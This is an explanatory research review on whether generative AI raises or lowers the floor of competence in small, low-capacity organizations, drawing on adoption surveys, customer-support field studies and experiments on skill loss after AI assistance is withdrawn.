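# Does AI assistance raise or lower the floor of competence among low-capacity organizations?

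## What would it mean for AI to raise or lower the floor?

Generative AI is software that writes text and computer code on request. It lets a person who knows little about a field produce a contract, a working program or a treatment plan that once took a specialist. Many organizations that cannot afford specialists now use it for this. Some researchers think the weakest organizations are catching up with the strong ones, while others think the weaker organizations' work only looks as good.

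A low-capacity organization is one without the staff, money or expertise to do its work reliably or to check it. One example is a lawyer who practises alone, mostly on evictions and divorces, and has just accepted a bankruptcy case. Nobody else will read the brief before it goes to the court. Another is a ten-person manufacturer of metal parts that has no safety engineer, so whoever has time handles the safety procedures. A third is a rural clinic with no doctor, where nurses and other health workers with shorter training diagnose and prescribe, and the nearest physician may be hours away.

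Being small does not make an organization weak. A solo patent lawyer with thirty years in one specialty may be the best in the city, while a large hospital with a third of its jobs unfilled may be unable to check its own work. But surveys record size and seldom competence, so researchers have to use figures on small firms as a proxy for figures on weak ones.

### How many small firms use AI, and for what

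The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) covers a survey of US firms with 1 to 499 employees, conducted between September and November 2025. Of these firms, 46 percent used AI, another 15 percent planned to start within a year, and 33 percent had no plans to. According to the San Francisco Fed, the share using AI or planning to rose from nearly 40 percent in the 2024 round to 61 percent a year later. Each round draws a new sample of volunteers, so some of that rise may come from differences in who answered.

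Most of this use is shallow. About half of the users described themselves as experimenting, and 7 percent had built AI fully into the business. The most common task was writing or marketing (83 percent of users), followed by individual productivity (61 percent), planning or analysis (51 percent), administration (38 percent), customer service (29 percent), process automation (21 percent) and coding (19 percent). An owner can usually tell whether a flyer is good but may have no idea whether a financial plan or a piece of code is sound.

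Among firms already using AI, 46 percent named accuracy as a challenge, more than named any other. Only 25 percent of firms planning to use AI named it, so firms probably discover the errors after they start, though they can report only the errors they notice.

A much larger government survey gives a figure about half as high. The Census Bureau asks 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups, whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six latest rounds, up to early October 2026, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. On average, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, as did 21.1 percent of those with five to nine, 22.1 percent with ten to nineteen, and 40.7 percent with 250 or more.

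Much of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from what they count. The Federal Reserve Banks asked whether the business or any of its employees used AI for work, and their definition included AI features in software the firm already had. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. A clerk who pastes a customer's contract into a chatbot changes the firm's work whether or not the owner knows about it, so the Banks' broader count is more useful for questions of competence. It is also less certain, because the Banks reach firms through partner organizations and mailing lists, and about a fifth of respondents skipped the optional questions on AI.

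Both figures are changing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, so the October figure suggests that the smallest firms have since begun to use it more. In Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), New York Fed economists put AI use among service firms of all sizes in their region at over 60 percent, up from 40 percent in 2025, so the 46 percent from autumn 2025 is probably already too low.

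### Output, skill and judgment

Once AI does part of the work, three abilities that used to rise and fall together can change separately. Assisted output is the work a person or organization produces with AI help. Unaided skill is what the same person can do when the AI is no longer available. The ability to judge means being able to tell whether a piece of work, one's own or the AI's, is right.

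Suppose that Ruth, the office manager of the ten-person manufacturer, has to write the procedure for cutting power to a machine before anyone reaches into it. An outside engineer says a safe procedure needs ten steps. Ruth includes four of them when working alone and seven when using an AI system, which also gives her clear headings and confident prose. Six months later the AI service is down for a day, and Ruth writes another procedure alone. It has four steps again, or three if she is out of practice. The engineer also gives her twenty procedures, half of which lack a vital step, and asks which ones are safe. She sorted twelve correctly before using AI, little better than guessing, and sorts eleven correctly now. AI has improved the procedures she writes with its help, but her unaided skill and her ability to judge procedures have stayed the same or declined.

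The new procedure has seven of the necessary steps instead of four, which would make the firm safer if nothing else changed. But the old procedure was clearly written by someone who did not know the subject, and a machinist who read it might well have gone to ask the owner. The new one has polish, meaning the surface qualities of good work, such as fluent prose, correct format or code that runs, which can be present when the substance is wrong. If everyone trusts the new procedure, its three missing steps could do more harm than the six missing from a document that nobody trusted. Whether the benefit of the extra steps outweighs the harm from misplaced trust depends on the task and on who reads the document, and only evidence can settle it.

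Koch's (2026) review of the research, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes the same separation: a novice with AI can produce work indistinguishable from an expert's because the system supplies part of the competence. Koch expects people to judge themselves by the quality of their output, and so to grow more confident without growing more knowledgeable. The remedy the review suggests is feedback from a source other than the output itself, such as expertise in the field or an outside check. Low-capacity organizations are short of such feedback.

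*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence. In the study, 246 Americans answered twenty logic problems from the law school entrance test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but believed they had got 16.5 right. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and believed they had got 15.3. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and 136 of the 246 participants beat that score.

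GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and current models are far stronger. The same people would probably score higher today, and their estimate of 16.5 might be right. But they would be no better at telling which answers were wrong.

### The floor and the average

The floor of competence is how well the weakest performers in a group do. It can fall while the average rises. Here are invented quality scores, out of 100, for five firms in one trade.

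| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Firm E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 58 |
| With AI | 22 | 58 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 64 |

Four of the five firms improved and the average rose by six points, so it would be accurate to report that AI had raised quality in the trade, even though Firm A's customers are worse off. For many purposes those customers are the ones who matter, because a patient goes to one clinic, not the average clinic, and the worst operator in an industry may cause a large share of its accidents.

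The floor can rise while the gap between weak and strong firms widens, as would have happened if Firm A had climbed from 30 to 35 while Firm E went from 80 to 95. The floor can also rise without any firm improving. If Firm A goes bankrupt, for example, the lowest score becomes Firm B's. A single lowest score depends heavily on luck, so researchers usually report on the bottom fifth or bottom half of a group.

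### Three possible answers

Researchers commonly set out two predictions. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes one camp that expects AI to help weaker workers most, which would narrow the gaps between people, and another that expects people who already have an advantage to use AI better and widen their lead. Polished AI output also makes a third result possible, which is the hardest to detect.

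The gap closes if weak organizations really do better work and come closer to the strong ones. Patients at the clinic without doctors then recover more often, and the solo lawyer wins cases they would otherwise have lost.

If weak organizations produce work that looks like the work of strong ones but lags as far behind in substance as before, the gap remains but is hidden. Customers, courts and inspectors can no longer tell the two apart by signs such as a badly formatted brief or a program that would not start.

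Weak organizations fall further behind if strong ones gain more from the same AI, or if weak ones act on bad advice that a stronger organization would have rejected.

These answers can all be true, for different tasks. AI might close the gap in letter-writing, hide it in legal research and widen it in business strategy.

### How researchers tell the answers apart

Among small firms that use AI, 71 percent told the Federal Reserve Banks that it had raised their productivity, and 39 percent said it had improved the quality of their goods or services. Those are opinions, and even an honest owner cannot know what the firm would have produced without AI. A randomized trial addresses this problem by giving AI to people chosen at random and comparing them with a control group that does without it. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads talent, experience and enthusiasm evenly across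 both groups, so AI very likely caused any later difference between them.

Control groups matter even more for the floor than for the average. If a hundred people take a test and the ten lowest scorers take it again, those ten will usually do better as a group even without help, because some of them had merely had a bad day. If a study gave AI to those ten and compared only their scores before and after, this improvement would look like an effect of the AI. The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues had a related weakness, because it compared its participants with people whom other researchers had tested earlier. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the published version covers two experiments with about 500 people, half with AI and half without.

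Trials usually report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely a group's scores spread around their average. On the logic problems, the unaided group averaged 9.45 with a standard deviation of 3.59. The AI users averaged 3.53 points more, a gain of almost exactly one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average person past about 84 percent of the unaided group, while a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves them past about 58 percent. The unit lets readers compare results measured on different scales, such as a test out of twenty and a firm's profits, but they need to know which group's standard deviation was used. Fernandes and colleagues report the gain as 1.23 because they divide by the AI users' standard deviation, which was only 2.88. Scores would bunch together like this if the gap between weaker and stronger performers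 were closing, but also if people copied from the same source.

An average gain, however large, doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the floor. To find out, researchers have to measure skill before the trial and report results separately for those who scored lowest.

Whether AI appears to raise the floor can depend on whether a study measures process or outcomes. A process measure records how people do or document their work, such as whether a nurse's notes are complete or a prescription follows the guidelines. An outcome measure records what the work achieves, such as whether patients recover or cases are won. Process measures take less time and money to collect, while outcome measures need large samples. If two patients in a hundred get worse, a trial needs thousands of patients to show that AI changed that rate. But an AI that writes text can improve a nurse's notes without improving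 the diagnosis behind them. If weak and strong clinics converge on process measures but not on outcomes, a study that measures only process will miss the remaining gap.

### From individuals to organizations

Most of the experiments studied individuals, and several of the best known took place inside companies that were already well run. Such companies have experts to copy and people who check the work. In the most famous study, of customer-support agents, the AI drew on the conversations of the company's own best agents, but a solo lawyer has no such colleagues. A manager may also catch an error in a junior consultant's AI-written memo, while a solo lawyer's work goes straight to the judge. Checking matters a great deal if most people behave like the participants in the logic experiments, who, Aalto University reports, usually sent ChatGPT one prompt per question and accepted the answer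 without questioning it.

Experimenters also tend to choose the task, whereas the owner of a struggling shop has to decide what to ask the AI about and which of its suggestions to follow. Those decisions take skill, as a trial of AI advice among small businesses in Kenya illustrated.

A good argument in the other direction is that weak organizations start from so little that even mediocre help may be a large improvement. If Ruth would otherwise have no procedure, it doesn't matter how her seven-step procedure compares with a safety engineer's. The volunteers who took a logic test alone with a chatbot are also more like solo practitioners than employees of a large company.

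Evidence on whole firms is thin and mixed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. By contrast, 71 percent of small American firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey reported a productivity gain. Part of the difference is that the Banks put this question only to AI users and left out those who were unsure. An owner who gets through email faster may also call that productivity, when an executive looking at the accounts would not.

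Yotzov and colleagues also found more AI use at firms that were already more productive, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links better commercial performance with using AI across more of the business. Both patterns would appear if weaker firms were falling behind, but also if AI did nothing for performance and successful firms had more money and time to try it.

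## Why did AI help the weakest customer-support agents most?

The best-known evidence that AI can raise the floor comes from customer-support agents who work by chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, some for the company and some for its subcontractors. Small-business owners contacted them about problems with payroll, taxes or locked accounts. A session lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it finding out what was wrong.

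Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to agents. Agents first had to take a three-hour online class, and only two people taught it, so members of the same team started months apart. About 5 percent of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70 percent had it by January 2021. The company also capped the number of users to save money, so many agents never got it.

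This uneven start gave the researchers a control group. They measured how much each agent's work changed after getting the assistant, then subtracted the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. This removes the effects of lasting differences between agents, such as talent, and of events that affect everyone, such as tax season. It cannot fully rule out that managers gave the assistant first to people who were about to improve anyway. But when the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the agent's team got its first user, the gain in problems solved was larger. A small randomized pilot in August 2020 gave similar results, though the researchers had no data on its control group and instead compared the pilot users with all the other agents who lacked the assistant.

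### Gains at the bottom, small losses at the top

The main measure was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. Before the assistant arrived, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved 82 percent of them, or roughly two an hour. The assistant added 0.30, a gain of 15 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents took on more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

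The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant, then divided them into fifths. With the assistant, the weakest fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36 percent. That implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9, close to the average agent's rate without AI. The weakest agents also improved the most on resolution rate and customer satisfaction, so they were not simply rushing. The strongest fifth solved no more problems an hour than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

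Gains also shrank with experience. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New hires who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a level that took eight to ten months without it. People still quote figures from an earlier version of the paper, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues circulated in 2023. It reported an average gain of 14 percent and a gain of 34 percent for novices and less skilled agents.

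To check that the weak agents were not just recovering from a bad month, the researchers plotted the raw productivity of weak, middling and strong agents before and after the rollout. Productivity rose in all three groups. If chance had produced the result, the strong agents' productivity should have fallen towards the average.

### How the assistant passed on good habits

The company that made the assistant started with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and trained it further on the software firm's own support chats. Each chat was labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and chats by top performers counted for more in training. The company then trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy or offered the right technical document, and to avoid unprofessional language.

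During a live chat, the assistant followed the conversation and showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documentation. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them. When the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it offered nothing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant helped weak agents because it passed on the best agents' habits, which are hard to write into a manual. For example, good agents ask more questions before proposing a solution, which takes a few minutes but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Managers coached agents once a week, but they could review only a few chats and often told agents to be quicker without explaining how. The assistant showed beginners what to type while the customer was waiting. The best agents already worked that way,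 so they had little to learn from it.

The chats give this account some support. The researchers scored how similar agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The similarity between strong and weak agents stayed at 0.55 without AI but rose to 0.61 with it, and the weak agents' writing changed more than the strong agents'. For comparison, a strong agent's own messages from before and after AI scored only 0.67 against each other. Copying from one source would also make messages more alike, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The evidence is more persuasive alongside the weak agents' better resolution rates. Danielle Li, one of the three researchers, told MIT Sloan that the tool was "not just auto-complete" and seemed to change how agents responded.

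The researchers offer two possible reasons for the best agents' small losses. The suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. Strong agents, like weak ones, followed the suggestions more over time, even though the quality of the strong agents' chats slipped. This could eventually hurt everyone, because the assistant learns from the best agents' chats and will have fewer new solutions to learn from if those agents start copying it.

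### When the assistant went down

A beginner who types what the screen suggests may produce more with AI assistance without learning anything. The researchers could check for this during technical outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for instance, a software engineer's test crashed the system, and almost every chat that morning went without suggestions.

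Agents who had been using the assistant still finished their chats 15 to 25 percent faster during outages than they had before they got it. Agents who lost the assistant one month after getting it were not much faster than before, but those who lost it after three months were. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who usually ignored them. This suggests that agents learned by trying suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted.

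The evidence has limits. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the customers who wrote in during one may have had different problems. The researchers had no record of whether each chat ended in a solution, only of its length, so agents who learned to finish faster may not have learned to solve more problems. Agents who followed the advice closely might also have improved without it.

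### Problems that are uncommon, but not too uncommon

Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and the assistant cut the time on these by about 10 percent. It cut the time by 11 percent on the rarest topics, which made up a tenth of chats, and by 14 percent on the moderately rare topics that made up the next 15 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this by the gap between the assistant's training data and each agent's experience. Even a new agent can reset a password, so advice on passwords adds little. On the rarest questions, the assistant had few past chats to train on. It helped most with problems the company had seen many times but any one agent had seldom met. When the researchers held a topic's overall frequency constant, the assistant cut the time agents took by 15 percent on the topics they had handled least often and by 10 percent on those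 they had handled most often.

This is encouraging for low-capacity organizations, because AI should help most with tasks that are rare for an organization but common elsewhere, and small organizations have many of these. A bankruptcy case is new to a solo lawyer who handles evictions, but other lawyers have written about thousands of them. However, someone new to a task is also the least able to notice a bad answer. The support assistant reduced that risk by making no suggestion when it had too little data, whereas a general chatbot will usually answer anyway.

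### Do newer studies agree?

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, and the rollout took place before ChatGPT existed. Later field studies of support work have mostly also found that beginners benefited most. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long trial by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster, and the suggestions were worth nearly five months of experience. Customers who were complaining again about an unsolved problem, such as repeated delivery failures, were barely happier, because better messages did not solve the problem.

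*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines a European financial company where the agents did not use the AI themselves. Software analysed all their recorded calls and gave the results to their trainers, who had previously reviewed three calls per agent. Calls became about 10 percent shorter overall, 17 percent shorter for newer agents and 7 percent shorter for longer-serving ones. Newer agents improved mostly by putting customers on hold less. Only two of the five teams got the new training during the study, so the result depends on a small number of trainers.

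*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, reports mixed results from a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Customers rated the service slightly higher on average, but they came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before.

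With AI, customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of agents rose by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale, but ratings of the strongest fifth fell by 0.28, and slightly more of their customers returned with the same problem. The strongest agents spent more time away from each chat, dealing with other customers, and replied more slowly in the later stages. Even for the weakest agents, the AI did not reduce the number of customers who came back. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules, which the assistant didn't change, fix what an agent may offer, such as a refund.

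The estimated effect of 0.81 points is probably too high. Among agents in the weakest fifth who were given the assistant, whether or not they used it, the average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. Some of that rise should have been ordinary recovery after a bad month, so the effect of AI should be smaller than 0.80. The study also estimates that a weak agent who used the suggestions in every chat would gain 2.14 points. That would put the weakest agents at 4.3, above the 4.0 that the best agents scored before the trial. AI plausibly helped the weakest agents most, but some of the narrowing of the gap between weak and strong agents may be due to chance.

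Whether customers return with unsolved problems is a better measure of the floor of competence than their ratings. At Alibaba, AI made the weakest agents faster and more pleasant to deal with, which customers value, but their customers' problems were as likely to remain unsolved as without it. In the American study, the weakest agents did solve a larger share of problems. The difference may come from the type of work. Software support depends on diagnosis, so asking good questions leads to better answers, while refund requests often depend on rules that agents can't change.

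*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a further trial at Alibaba, in which an AI system answered some customers itself while human workers supervised. These chats went faster but got lower ratings. Customers fared worst when the software called in a worker only after the customer had become angry. The workers then replied more slowly, wrote less and tried less hard to solve the problem. Workers who stepped in early, on their own initiative, did much better, and fewer of their customers contacted support again. A small firm that puts a chatbot on its website gets the automated part of this system but often has nobody watching the chats.

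### The same levelling with an ordinary chatbot

Two experiments with general-purpose chatbots show that AI can help in ways other than copying a company's best employees, so organizations without such employees can benefit too.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and randomly assigned half of them to have access to ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. According to the abstract, inequality between workers also decreased. ChatGPT had learned from enough good writing in general to improve the weaker writers' work without being trained on the best writers at their companies.

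*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts. One assignment, to develop and market a new product, was divided into 18 tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of these tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders scored 40 percent higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that weaker workers accounted for most of the improvement in both this experiment and the writing experiment.

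The researchers designed another assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to solve a business case by combining figures in a spreadsheet with remarks in interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent found the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" in the title is the uneven limit of what AI can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. Current models would probably solve this case, but they still have limits that users can't easily see.

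This result shows that AI can make competent people perform worse, but it is weaker evidence about how AI affects the least competent. Consultants at a leading firm got 84.5 percent right unaided. A shop owner who would get 30 percent right might do better with the same flawed advice, but the experiment didn't test anyone like that.

### What the employer supplied

In the support study, the employer gave the AI records of past conversations and their results, and had top performers whose work the AI could learn from. It also measured every agent's work and had managers who coached agents and took over difficult customers. A ten-person firm that buys a general chatbot has few of these things, though it needs some of them less than it would have in 2020.

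General models are trained on so much text that a small firm no longer needs a million old chats to get a competent letter. But the firm still has to supply the facts about its own circumstances, such as which machine has a faulty guard or what a particular judge expects, and it can do that only if someone realizes they matter. ChatGPT could also make up for the firm's lack of top performers on ordinary business writing. For a specialized job, though, nobody has marked which of its training examples turned out well for a similar organization.

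Measurement is harder to replace. The software company could detect small changes because it had three million chats. Suppose a bookkeeper answers 200 clients' questions a year and gets 82 percent of them right. Luck alone would move the yearly total between about 153 and 175 correct answers. If AI lowered the rate to 78 percent, the expected total would be 156, which is still within that range. The bookkeeper could not detect the drop even with a record of every mistake, which most small firms don't keep.

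A support agent who is stuck can also pass the customer to a manager, which a solo lawyer can't do. Customers asked for a manager in about 6 percent of chats, and the AI assistant reduced those requests by nearly a quarter. The support agents also had a narrow and fairly stable job: customers brought them problems, and the assistant suggested the next sentence. Business owners have to choose which problems to work on, and in the Kenyan trial of AI advice the stronger businesses gained more.

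*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares three field experiments and finds that productivity rose in all three, but that who benefited depended on how the employer had built AI into the work.

Small firms took part in the support study as customers. The software company had the conversation data and top performers, so the firms did not need their own. Its agents solved the firms' problems as often as before, in chats nearly four minutes shorter. An organization too small to supervise an AI system may therefore do better to buy a service from a company that uses one and measures the results.

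## Do people keep the ability when the AI is taken away?

The support agents who stayed fast during outages had used their assistant for months, and customers' replies showed them every day which suggestions worked. Most people who use a chatbot at work get less feedback. Researchers test whether people learn anything from using AI by giving it to some people for a task, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. The results conflict, and the reasons matter to any organization that depends on one person's skill.

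### The education gap with AI and without it

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. They classed 520 as less educated, meaning they had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of a further degree, if any. The other 654 had gone further. Each participant played an employee of a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store and received an email from their boss about a problem. They had to read a report with a chart and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards, depending on their replies and their answers to follow-up questions.

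Without AI, the more educated people scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large, because the less educated gained 1.242 and the more educated 0.834. AI improved diagnosis as well as prose, raising the share of people who found the root cause of the problem from 50 to 84 percent among the less educated and from 65 to 88 percent among the more educated. An AI model graded the replies, but two students who graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave very similar scores.

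Right after sending their replies, everyone answered three questions without AI. The first asked them to imagine that the boss had not read the email yet and wanted to know the root cause. The other two were multiple-choice questions about the report. Among less educated people, those who had been given AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among more educated people, the AI group scored 0.071 higher, which could be chance. Less educated people trailed more educated people by 0.200 among those who had been given AI and by 0.300 among those who had not, but this narrowing could also be chance.

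AI did no harm here, and the weaker group kept a little of what it had gained. The test was easy for anyone who had understood their own email. Most of the less educated AI users had just sent their boss the right explanation, and the main question asked them to repeat it. The gain was only 0.171, so many of them probably could not. Cruces and colleagues avoid describing the gain as learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

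### Good work from people who made little effort

To see who kept the gain, the researchers divided the 562 people with AI access by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with, and by whether they spent more or less time than the typical participant, a rough measure of effort. In the table below, 0 is the average score of a less educated person without AI.

| People with access to AI | Reply to the boss, with AI | Follow-up questions, without AI |
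|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use, more time | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Heavy AI use, less time | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Light AI use, more time | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Light AI use, less time | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Heavy users wrote equally good email replies whether or not they hurried, so a boss could not have told them apart by the emails alone. A few minutes later, those who had hurried scored 0.07, compared with 0.73 for those who had taken their time. Among the less educated, heavy users who had hurried scored 0.02, about the same as people who never had the assistant.

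The participants chose how long to spend, so this comparison is weaker than the one between people with and without AI. People who took more time may be more careful and would have answered better anyway. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but they had no measure of carefulness. Still, among people who took their time, heavy AI users did better on the follow-up than light users, so the assistant probably taught something to people who worked through its answers. Many users didn't, since about 64 percent pasted the assistant's text whole into their reply. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

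### Experiments in which AI users did worse

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with their notes and textbooks, some with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a GPT-4 tutor. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to offer hints rather than answers.

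Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook classes on the practice problems but 17 percent lower on the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127 percent higher on the practice problems and about the same on the exam. Both versions narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but on the exam the gap was as wide as in the textbook classes.

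GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But they concluded that its mistakes were not the main reason students did worse on the exam. They think students relied on the chatbot instead of thinking through the practice problems. Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

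Adults learning a skill for work can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers, who had never used a Python library (ready-made code that programmers build on) that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and half of them had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assistant group scored 17 percent lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

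The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. But 4 of these 26 programmers did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. On average, the assistant saved no significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

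Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write everything and pasted in the result. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two people also let it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the code. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86 percent. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, taking 22 minutes and averaging 65 percent. Four people who kept asking the assistant to check or repair their code took the longest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24 percent. These groups are tiny, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that time is a poor measure of effort to learn, since the slowest group worked hard at getting the assistant to fix the code but made very little effort to understand it.

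*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,222 Americans solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had a chatbot at first, then lost it without warning for the last three questions. The researchers gave the chatbot, GPT-5, the correct answers in advance, so its errors could not explain the results. In the largest experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of the final fraction problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone. On the final reading questions, chatbot users scored 76 percent and the others 89 percent. The chatbot users also gave up more often, skipping 8 percent of the final reading questions, compared with 1 percent for the others. An earlier fractions experiment found a wider gap, but its screening rules removed weak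 participants who worked alone and kept weak ones who had got through with the chatbot's help.

In the largest experiment, 61 percent of the people with the chatbot said they had mostly asked it for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, though they may have cared less.

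### Why the results differ

The table gives the four results in standard deviations. Each figure for the Turkish students is the difference in exam scores divided by the standard deviation of scores among students without AI.

| | People and model | Test without AI | AI users compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults, GPT-4.1 | Questions on the problem they had just solved | +0.17 (less educated), +0.07 (more educated) |
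| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students, GPT-4 | New problems like those they had practised | −0.19 (answers), −0.01 (hints) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, GPT-4o | Quiz on the new library | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, largest experiment | 585 adults, GPT-5 | New problems like those they had practised | −0.20 |

The biggest difference between the studies is probably what the tests required. In Argentina, people who had used AI had already seen a good answer to the main question and only had to remember it. The Turkish students and the Americans had to solve new problems, and seeing the answers to old ones had helped them little. Both abilities matter at work. An accountant, for example, has to explain last week's advice to a client and also handle the next client's question. The Argentine experiment tested only the first ability.

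The people without AI also had very different chances to learn. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer, the programmers could run their code and see it fail, and the Turkish students had a teacher's worked examples. People who let AI do this practice for them missed what it would have taught. The Argentines without AI had a single problem and no feedback, and half of the less educated never found the root cause, so they had little to remember afterwards. AI probably damages skill most when it replaces practice that would have taught something, and least when the person would otherwise have failed without finding out why.

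That is mildly good news for the weakest organizations. Ruth, the office manager who wrote safety procedures with no engineer to correct them, was learning almost nothing from the work, so she had much less learning to lose than a trainee who works beside a good accountant.

It also matters whether the tool gives hints or answers. The Turkish experiment shows this most clearly because the researchers decided which students got which. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Argentine assistant would draft the entire email on request, about two thirds of its users asked for that, and on average they still did no worse afterwards.

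Pay may partly explain why the results differed. The Argentines knew their pay depended on their answers to the follow-up questions, whereas the programmers and the Americans earned the same whatever they scored. People with no reason to learn may sensibly let the AI do the work. But the Turkish students did worse even though their exams counted towards their grades, so a reason to learn does not protect people who believe they are already learning.

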